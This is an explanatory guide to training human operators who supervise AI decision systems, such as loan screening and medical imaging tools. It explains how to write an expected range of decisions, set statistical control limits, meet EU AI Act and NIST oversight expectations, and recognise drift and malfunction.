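# Training operators to know an AI system's expected decisions and recognise deviations

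## What operators are asked to recognise, and who requires it

Many organisations let an AI system make or recommend decisions and appoint people to watch over it. An operator works with or supervises an AI system in use and can report, override or stop it. Operators have rarely built the system, and many know little about machine learning, but their employers rely on them to notice when it stops behaving as intended. They can do this only if they know what its normal decisions look like, so their training covers the decisions to expect and the signs that the system has departed from them.

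The operator's job varies widely. A lender's system, for example, screens 400 loan applications a day and recommends approving or refusing each one, or refers it to a person. A loan officer supervises these decisions, opening some of the files and letting most of them pass. No single decision is urgent, but the job is difficult because there are so many decisions and nearly all of them are fine.

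Radiologists see fewer cases and look at every one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that searches head CT scans for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency clinician reviews the flags, reads the images and decides on treatment, usually in a hurry. The patient goes untreated if both the tool and the clinician miss a bleed, and may undergo an unnecessary intervention if the clinician accepts a false flag.

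In an industrial control room, nobody reviews an AI system's decisions one by one. If an AI system adjusts the chlorine dose at a waterworks every few minutes, for example, the shift operator watches trend lines and alarms through long stretches in which nothing happens. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to this kind of work. When something goes wrong, the operator may have only minutes to act.

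Each of these people operates a system that one organisation, the provider, develops and another, the deployer, uses. The loan officer works for the deployer and may never have spoken to the provider, although the provider knows most about how the system fails.

### The vocabulary

The expected range is the written description of the decisions, rates and behaviour that a system should show when it works as intended under stated conditions. For example, the lender might expect the system to approve between 210 and 270 of the 400 applications on an ordinary working day (the figures are invented), never to approve one without a verified income, and to refer every application above a set amount to a person. The approval figures come from a baseline, meaning the measurements from a period of accepted operation against which the lender compares later behaviour. In this example, the baseline average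 was 240 approvals a day. The stated conditions matter because a range taken from ordinary weekdays is a poor guide to the week before Christmas.

A deviation is a decision or pattern of decisions outside the expected range, whatever its cause. A day with 180 approvals is a deviation, and so is one approval without a verified income. A deviation does not necessarily mean that anything is wrong.

Drift is a gradual or sudden change that makes a system less reliable, and it takes two forms. In the first, the inputs change. For example, the lender starts advertising to freelancers, and applications arrive from people with irregular incomes, who were rare in the model's training data. An attentive loan officer can notice this because the files look different. In the second, the relation between inputs and correct answers changes. For example, rents and interest rates jump, and households with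 the same incomes and debts as last year's applicants now miss more payments. The system still approves about 240 applications a day, but more of those approvals are mistakes. Neither the files nor the officer's screen shows any change, and the mistakes become apparent months later, when borrowers miss repayments.

A malfunction is a fault in the model, its software or its data supply that produces wrong or missing outputs. Suppose a payroll company that supplies income data starts sending monthly figures where the system expects annual ones. A nurse who earns 36,000 a year now appears to earn 3,000 a year, and the system refuses her. Unlike drift, where the software works as before but the world has changed, a malfunction means that something has broken and somebody can fix it.

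The remaining term, automation bias, is an operator's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads to two kinds of error. A loan officer who overlooks the nurse's case because the system raised no warning has made an omission error. If she opens the file, sees a payslip that contradicts the refusal and confirms the refusal anyway, she has made a commission error.

### Wrong decisions, unusual decisions and malfunctions

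An AI system's decision can be outside the expected range without being wrong or meaning that the system is broken, and it can be wrong or come from a broken system while staying within that range. An operator who confuses these conditions will look for the problem in the wrong place.

Some wrong decisions lie inside the expected range. If the lender's system errs in 5 per cent of cases, it makes 20 wrong decisions on a normal day. It might refuse a carpenter because his income dips every winter, even though he would have repaid. The day's total of 238 approvals is still within the range, and all the rules hold. Knowing the range doesn't help the loan officer spot these errors, because the baseline period also contained about 20 a day. Knowledge of the trade, or of the kinds of case that the system handles badly, does help her. Similarly, if the system was already refusing applicants from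 one district unfairly during the baseline period, the lender has included those refusals in its description of normal behaviour, and comparing decisions with that description will not expose them.

Correct decisions can also fall outside the expected range. If a car plant closes and several hundred of its former workers apply for loans in one week, approvals might drop to 170 a day because the system is soundly refusing more applicants. The loan officer should notice the drop and ask why. If she took it as proof of error and started overriding refusals, she would make the lending worse. Gaube and colleagues cite earlier research in which human oversight introduced inaccuracies and biases. The most demanding standard in their account of effective oversight is that people correct the erroneous outputs while relying on the good ones.

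A real malfunction can leave daily approvals inside or outside the expected range. If the monthly-income fault affects every applicant, approvals collapse and anyone can see it. But a fault limited to customers of one small payroll company may affect only eight applications a day. The system would normally approve about five of those but now refuses all eight, so the daily total falls from 240 to 235, which is well within the range. Separate ranges for each data supplier would show the fault at once, but operators would have many more numbers to watch.

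The expected range is therefore good for detecting faults and changes that are large enough to shift a rate or that break a fixed rule. It is weak at catching scattered errors and faults confined to a few cases, and it may not reveal a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers until the outcomes are known. Operators need to know these limits as well as the range itself. Otherwise a day of normal figures will reassure them about decisions that those figures don't test.

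### When monitoring succeeds

Gaube and colleagues, a group of twenty researchers from computer science, psychology, law and neighbouring fields, define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe, so an organisation cannot show that its oversight works merely by assigning someone to do it.

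"Deliberate" means that someone has to designate the people who oversee the system, train them and give them a place in the organisation. The work may also span several layers. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects the AI-generated report on one patient. In systemic oversight, a developer or safety officer looks at results over days or weeks and may have the system retrained. Compliance officers enforce regulations and contracts. This division affects what anyone can fairly ask of the loan officer. A changed relation between income and repayment shows up only in the aggregate, so someone with the repayment data has to look for it. She can report an odd run of cases to that person, and may be the first to notice the pattern.

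Gaube and colleagues treat the monitoring itself as signal detection, an idea from the psychology of perception. An observer has to tell a signal from background noise, and can err by missing a real signal or by raising a false alarm. If the loan officer queries every refusal that looks slightly odd, she will catch more faults but also waste more time on sound decisions. In their account, overseers collect cues until there is enough evidence to justify intervening. Three conditions have to hold for this to succeed, and the fault in the payroll data shows how each can fail.

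Operators need access to the relevant cue. Useful cues include deviations from the expected distribution of outputs, violations of rules in the field, valid confidence estimates and signs that the conditions of use no longer match those of training. If the loan officer's screen shows only a name, an amount and a recommendation, she cannot see the false income figure, however well the lender has trained her. Similar problems arise when information arrives late or is scattered over several systems, for example, when the payslip is in one program and the system's income field is in another.

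She must then detect the cue. Eight strange refusals among 400 applications are easy to miss, especially if the figure is in small type at the bottom of the page or she has half a minute for each file. Poor motivation and poor training also make cues easier to miss. Detection is easier with alerts, a clear display, and training that directs attention to the cues that matter.

Finally, she must interpret what she notices correctly. If she sees that the system has refused three well-paid nurses in a morning, she may conclude that the lender has tightened its policy, or that the system has information about these applicants that she lacks. Her interpretation depends on her prior beliefs and on the consequences she expects from a false alarm. Gaube and colleagues recommend clear standards for what counts as problematic behaviour, records that let people trace a decision, and feedback on how past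 judgements turned out.

Losses at each stage compound. If a cue is available for 80 per cent of faults, operators detect 80 per cent of the available cues, and they read 80 per cent of the detected cues correctly, then they recognise only about 51 per cent of the faults (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), although no single stage looks bad. Training acts mainly on the second and third stages, so an organisation whose screens hide the cue will gain little by responding to every missed fault with another course.

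The framework came out of a 2025 research seminar and draws on older work about people and automation. It was turned into a template and applied to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, the exercise showed that two designated overseers might each leave the job to the other. None of this measures whether operators who meet the three conditions catch more errors than operators who do not. The conditions are best used to find out where recognition broke down, and they are hard to do without for that purpose, because a cue that was never displayed needs a different remedy from one that an operator misread.

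### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act attaches duties of this kind to "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness and many AI tools that count as medical devices. The Act's use of "operator" can mislead. *Article 3*, the European Commission's official text of the Act's definitions, defines an operator as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. The loan officer is instead one of the "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned".

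The European Commission's *Article 14*, in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, requires that a system enable the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its relevant capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation. This is partly so that they can notice and deal with "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance" (paragraph 4(a)). They must also be able to remain aware of "automation bias" (paragraph 4(b)), interpret the output correctly, and disregard it or stop the system.

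Article 14 requires that detection be made possible but does not guarantee that operators will detect anything, so a missed anomaly does not by itself prove a breach. The Act does not explain what an anomaly is, and the 70 or so terms defined in Article 3 do not include "anomaly", "dysfunction" or "unexpected performance". Someone must specify the expected performance before any performance can be classed as unexpected.

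Part of that expectation has to come from the provider. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to come with instructions for use that state its intended purpose, its expected level of accuracy, the metrics used to measure that accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. Where appropriate, the instructions also cover performance for specific groups of people and specifications for the input data. They must describe the oversight measures and any changes to the system that the provider planned in advance. This information helps a deployer set an expected range, but the provider does not have to state, for example, how many of 400 applications the system should approve at a particular lender. The provider could hardly know that number, because it depends on who applies there, so the deployer has to measure it.

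The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system according to its instructions for use and, so far as they control the input data, ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend its use. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If EU financial services law already regulates a financial institution's internal governance, the institution fulfils the monitoring duty by complying with those rules, but it must still assign trained people to oversight.

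None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, set new starting dates because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a law firm's note, gives the regulation's publication date as 24 July 2026, and it took effect three days later. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, which Annex III lists, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk as regulated products or parts of them, under Annex I. The loan-screening system belongs to the first group. The CT tool belongs to the second if it counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment.

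It is harder to tell which rules apply to control rooms. The chlorine controller might fall under Annex III as a safety component of the water supply. An AI component built into a machine is treated differently, because the Parliament and Council moved machinery to a part of Annex I where Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not apply directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The list of articles those requirements must reflect includes Articles 13 and 14 but omits Article 26, which contains the duty to assign trained people.

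The Act also exempts high-risk systems that enter service before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private lender that installs its screening system in 2026 and leaves the design alone could therefore stay outside these duties for years. This is awkward because an old model that nobody has worked on may well drift. The amended article leaves open whether retraining such a model would count as a significant change of design.

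The duty in Article 4 applies now, and to all AI systems, high-risk or not. It concerns AI literacy, the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of it. Since July 2026 they must instead "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", in light of the staff's knowledge and experience and the context of use, but they need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. The Parliament and Council justified the change by citing the burden on firms, particularly smaller ones. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. A lender that runs a sensible course has probably done what Article 4 requires, even if some of its loan officers still cannot recognise a deviation.

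### Voluntary guidance

American guidance is more specific about operators but is not binding. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a framework for managing AI risks and a Playbook of suggested actions. The Playbook advises organisations to set proficiency requirements for operators, write training materials about a system's use and known limitations, and create certification procedures that make clear what lies beyond the system's operational boundaries. It also recommends that operators take part in testing under conditions close to real use, so that their experience helps set those boundaries and the acceptable level of performance. If an organisation makes extensive changes to its oversight practices, the Playbook recommends testing them again.

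NIST's Playbook advises drawing on what professionals such as physicians already know about their own field when they work with an AI system, and it plays down the need to educate them about AI. That advice fits the case of the refused carpenter, where a loan officer overturns the refusal because she understands seasonal trades. It fits the payroll fault less well, because there she also has to realise that a data feed can fail.

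For guidance on what records to keep about human oversight, the Playbook refers organisations to the AI accountability framework that the US Government Accountability Office wrote for federal agencies. An organisation needs more than an attendance list to answer either of the accompanying questions: how does it assess whether its personnel have the skills, training, resources and domain knowledge for their responsibilities, and has it properly trained the relevant staff to interpret the model's output and to detect and manage bias in data?

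NIST (2026) still lists how to balance human and automated checks among the open questions in monitoring AI systems after deployment. It is firmer about the standard of comparison, advising organisations to define acceptable limits for a system's performance, for instance in the distribution of its errors, and to set out how to correct course when the system goes beyond them. This goes further towards a written expected range than Article 13, which obliges a provider to state the accuracy that deployers can expect. However, a lender is free to ignore NIST's advice.

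## Writing down the expected range of decisions

The lender first collects what the provider knows about the system's purpose, limits and test results, then runs the system on local applications for a baseline period. It drafts the expected range from both, asks people who know lending to look for flaws in the draft, and gives the finished document a version number and an owner.

### What the provider can supply

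Providers describe their systems in several kinds of document. A model card is a short summary of a model's intended use, test results and known limitations. Medical AI comes with instructions for use. Developers of automated vehicles define an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and times of day they designed the driving system for. Whatever the format, the lender needs to learn what the system is for, which applications it cannot handle, how well each version performed, and on which applicants it was tested.

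The exclusions are often the most useful part, because operators can apply them directly. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a Google system that reads mammograms. The system does not accept images smaller than 3,000 by 2,000 pixels, examinations with missing or extra views, or images of women with breast implants. Anyone in the clinic can check these points without knowing how the model works. The lender's provider might similarly have tested its system only on applicants with at least twelve months of bank records.

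Test results need more caution. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of published studies, reports that several of them do not state which version of a system they tested, although a result for version 1.7.0 of a product supports no claim about the product in general. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* points out that most studies also test one algorithm at one site on a single make of machine. For some systems, there are few test results to collect. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that researchers could link only 2.5 per cent of the 1,357 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised to registered prospective trials.

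Where figures exist, they may not hold elsewhere. Epic Systems supplies US hospitals with electronic health records and prediction models to go with them. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) gathered 22 outside studies of these models, covering more than 2.3 million patients. It compared the models by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a patient who has the outcome than to one who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 for its original model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The outside studies averaged 0.65, with individual results from 0.54 to 0.72. Epic's end-of-life index fell from 0.89 to 0.76, while its index of patient deterioration held up well (0.80 against 0.79).

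Local results can also be better than the provider's. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of the sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, each of which had first tuned it to its own records. Epic's internal tests had given an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.86, while the four health systems obtained 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92. Patients and record-keeping differ between hospitals, so a gap between local and reported figures does not necessarily mean that the provider exaggerated.

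It is sensible to take the exclusions and known weaknesses from the provider, who has seen the system fail in more places, but to check the provider's performance figures. AI Verify, a testing framework from Singapore, includes this in its checklist as a task for users of a third-party model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Crosswalk Combined with Description from Individual Elements of the AI Verify Process* reproduces the checklist.

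### Measuring a baseline on local cases

The safest way to obtain local figures is a silent trial, in which the system processes real cases as they arrive but nobody acts on its output. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, regard the shortage of such local evidence as a major gap in the medical use of AI. In a silent trial at the lender, loan officers would keep deciding applications as before while the system recorded what it would have decided.

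Kelly and colleagues ran one at 12 screening sites in London, and the results show why this step is worthwhile. Google's system scores each mammogram and recommends recalling the woman for further tests if the score exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using older mammograms, mostly from 2016, and aimed for a recall rate no more than two percentage points above that of the first human reader. After about two weeks, the system had recommended recalling 11.3 per cent of women at one screening service and 12.3 per cent at the other, while the human readers recalled 3.8 and 5.3 per cent. After the researchers raised the threshold, the system's rates fell to 6.7 and 10 per cent. The human readers' rate was 4.7 per cent at both services, so only the first service met the target.

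The system's AUROC was 0.98 in both the historical data and the silent trial. AUROC measures how well a system ranks cases, so it can stay high while the share of cases above a fixed threshold changes a great deal. Kelly and colleagues attribute the change to newer mammography machines, a different mix of cases and human readers who had begun recalling patients less often. Wong and colleagues found a similar problem with thresholds across hospitals. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have had to raise an alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. A hospital that based its expected range on another hospital's alert score would be comparing its system with the wrong standard.

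Suppose, again with invented figures, the lender runs its silent trial for 60 working days at 400 applications a day. Of the 24,000 applications, the system approves 62 per cent, refuses 30 per cent and refers 8 per cent to a person. On an average day that makes 248 approvals, 120 refusals and 32 referrals. These figures replace the rough average of 240 approvals the lender started with. With so many cases, chance alone is unlikely to shift the 62 per cent by more than about 0.6 of a percentage point.

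There is no agreed standard for how long such a trial should last. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review of silent trials in medicine that found a lack of clear guidelines and huge variation in how people conduct them. Kelly and colleagues ran theirs for about eight weeks and would have preferred longer. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month test of a model that predicts length of stay at a children's hospital, which had only 1,052 admissions in that time, or about 175 a month. The lender gets more cases than that in half a day. Its difficulty is covering seasonal variation, because 60 working days include several month-ends but at most one Christmas.

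A silent trial also does not show whether the decisions were right. Kelly and colleagues watched the recall rate because they did not yet know which women had cancer, and the lender will not know for months who repays. Until then, the lender can compare the system's decisions with its officers' and run the system on old loans whose outcome is known. The check on old loans covers only people who received a loan, since nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

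The trial also does not show how officers behave once they can see the recommendations. In a British hospital trial of AI for chest X-rays, clinicians could not see the output, which removed any risk of automation bias. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that the results informed the system's settings and its safety documents. Because a baseline of this kind describes only the system, the lender should keep measuring through the first weeks of live use and also record how often officers override the recommendations.

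### What the range contains

Existing templates help with the headings, but the lender has to supply the numbers. The template by Gaube and colleagues has fields for a system's inputs and outputs, its degree of autonomy, its known failure modes and the thresholds at which overseers should act. The AI Verify checklist includes recording the statistical distribution of inputs and outputs, so that organisations can flag divergence when the model is retrained. A usable range has seven components.

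It begins with the permitted outputs. The lender's system may approve, refuse or refer an application, and it may return no result if data are missing. Anything else, such as an approval for a different amount from the one the applicant requested, is a deviation as soon as it appears. The list should include "no result" because few systems can process every case. Kelly and colleagues note that a screening service would still have to be able to call on a second human reader for the mammograms that the AI could not handle. (An AI agent, which can take many kinds of action, needs a list of permitted actions instead.)

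Hard rules are those that no decision may break, such as the lender's rules on verified income and on referring applications above, say, 40,000. An operator can check a hard rule from a single file without statistics. A rule with exceptions does not belong on this list, because officers who have seen five justified breaches will probably accept the sixth without checking whether it is justified.

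The expected range needs to include the baseline rates of approval, refusal and referral. If approvals stay at 62 per cent while referrals double from 8 to 16 per cent, refusals have fallen from 30 to 22 per cent, and a range that covered only approvals would not show the change.

Rates by subgroup can reveal problems that don't show in the overall rates. The lender might separate applications by district, type of employment and supplier of income data. If the system refused all eight of a day's applications from the small payroll company, the problem would be easy to recognise, since chance alone would produce this result only about once in 15,000 days. Moderate changes take many more applications to detect. If 40 freelancers apply each day and the system normally approves half of them, their daily approval rate can range from 26 to 74 per cent by chance, but over 20 working days it should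 stay between 45 and 55 per cent. The lender should therefore review this rate monthly.

Accuracy by subgroup is even harder to establish. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring to within five percentage points the share of cancers detected takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each subgroup, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. Two months of data from two services were not enough for a conclusive fairness analysis. The lender will have the same problem when it compares missed repayments between groups, because most borrowers repay.

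The next component is the spread of confidence scores, which many systems attach to decisions to indicate how certain each one is. In the lender's baseline, 15 per cent of applications might score within five points of the line between approval and refusal. If that share rises to 30 per cent while the approval rate stays the same, the system is receiving more applications that it cannot clearly separate. The lender should compare scores with the baseline and not read them as probabilities. A score of 90 need not mean that nine out of ten such decisions are right, and Kelly and colleagues found that Google's scores were not perfectly calibrated as probabilities of disease.

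Input conditions describe the cases on which the provider and the lender have tested the system. They can be as specific as the model of machine that produced an image. In the historical data that Kelly and colleagues used, Google's system recalled 6.3 per cent of women whose images came from one Hologic machine and 10.9 per cent of women imaged on a newer one. The lender's conditions might be an income between 12,000 and 150,000 a year, twelve months of bank records and an application for a personal loan. The nurse whose income appeared as 3,000 a year would have fallen outside these conditions, so an officer could have caught the payroll fault from her file alone. The AI Verify checklist also suggests displaying an outlier score with each prediction to show how unusual the case is compared with the training data.

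Finally, the written range includes sample cases for operators to compare files with. A typical case would be a teacher on a steady salary who asks for 8,000 and gets a clear approval. The carpenter with the seasonal income is a borderline case, where either decision would be normal and the officer's own judgement matters most. Approving a file with a blank income field is out of range.

### Setting the limits

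A daily approval rate moves even when nothing is wrong, because every day brings different applicants. Control limits are the bounds within which a measured rate should stay if only chance variation is at work. To derive them, suppose that the system approves each application with the same probability p, independently of all the others. The share of approvals among n applications will then typically miss p by about one standard error, which is

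√(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.62 and n = 400, the standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 400), or about 2.4 percentage points. A common choice is to set the limits three standard errors either side of the baseline, which here gives about 55 and 69 per cent.

Sixteen loan officers share the lender's 400 daily applications, so each sees 25. The standard error for 25 cases is 9.7 points, four times as large as for 400, and the limits run from about 33 to 91 per cent.

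| Outcome | Baseline | Limits for the team's 400 cases | Limits for one operator's 25 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 62% | 55–69% (219 to 277 cases) | 33–91% (9 to 22 cases) |
| Refused | 30% | 23–37% (93 to 147 cases) | 3–57% (1 to 14 cases) |
| Referred | 8% | 4–12% (16 to 48 cases) | 0–24% (0 to 6 cases) |

The limits in the right-hand column are so wide that they are almost useless. If a fault halved the approval rate to 31 per cent, the team's total would fall to about 124, far below the limit of 219. But each officer would see about eight approvals among 25 applications, and about six of the sixteen officers would still be within their own limits. An officer who worries about her personal approval rate will raise false alarms when approvals are low by chance, and may feel reassured when there is a real fault.

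The team therefore has to check rates together, with someone adding up the 400 decisions and comparing the total with the limits. Each officer has to watch for breaches of the hard rules, because even one approval without a verified income is a deviation, and the officer who sees it may be the only one who ever opens that file.

The lender could choose narrower limits. At two standard errors, the team's approval rate would have to stay between about 57 and 67 per cent. It would fall outside these limits by chance on about one working day in 22, or roughly once a month, compared with one day in 370 for three standard errors. But if the approval rate really fell to 57 per cent, it would break the narrow limits on about half of all days and the wide ones on only about one day in six. The better choice depends on how much work a false alarm creates. If the team leader can deal with one in ten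 minutes, one a month is acceptable. But with 20 subgroups, each with its own daily limits at two standard errors, the lender could expect nearly one false alarm a day, and people would soon stop looking into them.

The formula also assumes that all days are alike apart from chance, which is rarely true. Kelly and colleagues found that the women attending varied substantially from week to week, and warn that this variation makes drift hard to detect. The lender can check the assumption by comparing the standard deviation from the formula with the actual one across its 60 baseline days. If the daily approval rates had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, rather than the formula's 2.4, the lender should use 3.5. Its limits would then be about 52 and 73 per cent.

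Some of that variation is seasonal. If the approval rate always drops to 55 per cent in the two weeks before Christmas, limits based on ordinary weeks will trigger an alarm on nearly half of those days. A seasonal baseline avoids this, but the lender needs at least a year of data to build one, and a single year includes only one December. The lender could instead compare each day with the month before. That adjusts to the seasons, but it also adjusts to slow drift, so an approval rate that fell by one point a month would rarely break the limits, even though it would be down to 50 per cent after a year. The best compromise for most organisations is probably a fixed baseline with a few exceptions for specific dates.

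### Challenging the draft

Adjusting the limits cannot fix a baseline distorted by unfair refusals in one district or by a data fault present from the first day. Suppose the system approved only 45 per cent of the district's applicants during the 60 days. If the provider later corrected the model and the rate rose to 60 per cent, the limits would flag the correction as a deviation.

People who know the work should find such problems before the range takes effect. The lender could give the draft and a random sample of a few hundred baseline decisions to a debt collector, a compliance officer and two experienced loan officers. They would look for wrong decisions that the draft treats as normal, sound decisions that it would flag, and kinds of applicant missing from the sample cases. They can also submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in the district. A guide by Spain's AI supervisory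 agency, AESIA (2025), suggests a similar check in its example of a system that grants social aid, where the responsible staff should receive information on how uniformly the system treats families with similar characteristics.

US bank regulators ask for this kind of scrutiny for models in general. They revised their guidance in April 2026, and RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a short summary, lists "effective independent challenge" among its main points. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says the regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but a small lender can use the idea too. Independence matters because whoever wrote the range or chose the system has a reason to find it satisfactory.

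### Versions, ownership and length

An expected range describes one version of a system with particular settings and data sources. Its first line should therefore identify the system version, settings and data sources, along with the dates of the baseline period and the version number of the range itself. A product's name is not enough, because versions of the same product can behave quite differently. Wong and colleagues report that in August 2025 more than 100 health care organisations were still using Epic's original sepsis model, while 95 had moved to its successor, which behaves quite differently.

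A range can go out of date even if nobody changes the AI system. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a British screening programme in which a provider's preset threshold led to a recall rate of 48.3 per cent, which local calibration reduced to 13 per cent. Recall rates also roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography machines, so the programme needed a separate threshold for each version of that software. The lender could have the same problem if a payroll company changed the format of its data.

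If nobody updates the range after a change, it can raise false alarms and hide real faults. Suppose a new version of the lender's model rightly approves 66 per cent of applications, or 264 a day. Under the old limits of 219 and 277, about one normal day in thirteen would look too high, while a fault that cut approvals by 40 a day, to 224, would still look normal. Limits of 236 and 292, set for the new version, would expose the fault on the first day.

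The lender should decide in advance what triggers a revision. The AI Verify checklist suggests reviewing a system at fixed intervals, for example every two years, or after events such as new data, a change in outside circumstances or a substantial modification. Two years is too long for a lender whose applicants change with interest rates, so the events matter more. Before a new model version takes over, the lender can run it alongside the old one without using its output, and list the applications on which they disagree. The comparison provides a new baseline and the examples officers will need when they retrain. The hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied kept calculating the old model's scores in the background after they switched, which allowed a direct comparison on the same patients.

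The written range needs one named owner, who receives notices of changes from the provider and the data suppliers, decides whether the range still holds, and withdraws old copies. Two joint owners might each leave the job to the other, a risk that Gaube and colleagues found with two overseers in hiring. Evidence on how well ownership works is scarce. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of studies on AI in use, researchers repeatedly call for clear ownership and reporting structures, but few have shown how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

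The owner also has to keep the document short. Completing every field of the template by Gaube and colleagues for each layer of oversight would give auditors and developers a thorough record, but loan officers would not consult it between files. The lender can put the provider's test results, subgroup rates and calculations in an annex for the owner and the team leader. The officers then get a single page with the permitted outputs, hard rules, input conditions and half a dozen sample cases. The team's daily limits can go at the bottom, with the name of the person who checks them.

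## Signs of drift and malfunction that an operator can see

Some signs of trouble appear in a single file, and others only when someone compares many files. A loan officer who sees 25 files a day may miss a pattern that the team leader can see in the totals for all 400. Some signs come from outside the system, such as a supplier's email or an applicant's complaint. Most signs have several possible causes, including harmless ones.

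### In a single case

Impossible values are the easiest to recognise. An officer can see that a negative rent or a date of birth in 2031 is wrong without knowing anything about the model. The cause usually lies in the data. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, an interview study in acute care, reports that clinicians' doubts about an algorithm often stemmed from inconsistent records or sensor readings. One emergency physician complained of "a lot of garbage when it comes to vital signs". A single bad value may be one applicant's typing error, so the officer should check a few more files from the same source before concluding that a feed has failed.

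An operator can just as easily see a broken hard rule, such as an approval without a verified income. Ordinary software around the model often enforces these rules, so a breach suggests that somebody changed a setting or that a check no longer runs.

Sometimes the stated reason does not match the file. For example, the system refuses a midwife for "short employment history", but her file shows eleven years at one hospital. The system may have read a wrong value or somebody else's data. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a health trial in which staff removed some fraudulent participants but the algorithm's list still included them. As a result, the algorithm gave one participant the option meant for another. The decision can also be sound when the stated reason is wrong, because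 many systems produce their reasons with a separate method that only approximates the model. The officer should therefore check the data field the reason refers to before disputing the refusal.

Systems that write text also produce mismatches. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* collects Reddit posts about AI scribes, which draft notes of medical consultations. One contributor reported that their scribe often confused male and female patients. The posts are unverified, but a reader who knows the patient would catch that error at once.

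High confidence on an unfamiliar input is harder to spot, because a high score looks reassuring. Suppose a circus performer with five months of bank records, paid partly in a foreign currency, scores 97 out of 100. A model computes a score for any input it can process, and the score may not drop when the input is unlike the training data. The officer can check the file against the input conditions on her page, which require twelve months of records.

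### Across cases

People often read too much into runs of the same outcome. The system refuses 30 per cent of applications, so if the files arrive in random order, an officer who handles 25 a day will see five or more refusals in a row about once in 28 working days. In a team of sixteen officers, at least one will see such a run on more than four days in ten. Eight in a row is more suspicious, because chance produces a run that long across the whole team only about once in 74 working days. A shorter run is also worth checking if the applicants share an employer or a data supplier.

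Missing data can cause runs of the same decision. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*, a paper on sepsis detection, describes a theoretical risk that an algorithm will predict "low risk" because the patient has had too few tests. Similarly, a lender's system might treat a missing record of past defaults as a clean one and approve applicant after applicant.

A fault may instead affect one category of applicant. Loan officers can name the groups worth counting separately. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a method for finding subgroups in which a model's performance has fallen unusually far, and recommends asking experts in the field how large a subgroup and its drop in performance must be to matter.

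The evidence suggests that overrides are a noisy sign of malfunction, although they pool the judgement of the whole team and *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, includes override patterns among the things to monitor once a tool is in use. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was correct in 75 per cent of trials and participants overrode it in 30.5 per cent. They overrode correct advice in 20.8 per cent of trials and wrong advice in only 9.7 per cent, so about two overrides in three were mistakes. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical AI systems for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Two of them had records of how staff acknowledged or overrode alerts, but these records did not clearly track the decline in performance of either system. If the lender's overrides double in a week, the team leader should read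 the overridden files and also check whether new officers have just started.

Confidence scores can crowd near the line between approval and refusal, or bunch at a single value. Forty applications scoring exactly 71, for example, suggest that the system is substituting a default value for a missing input.

### Around the system

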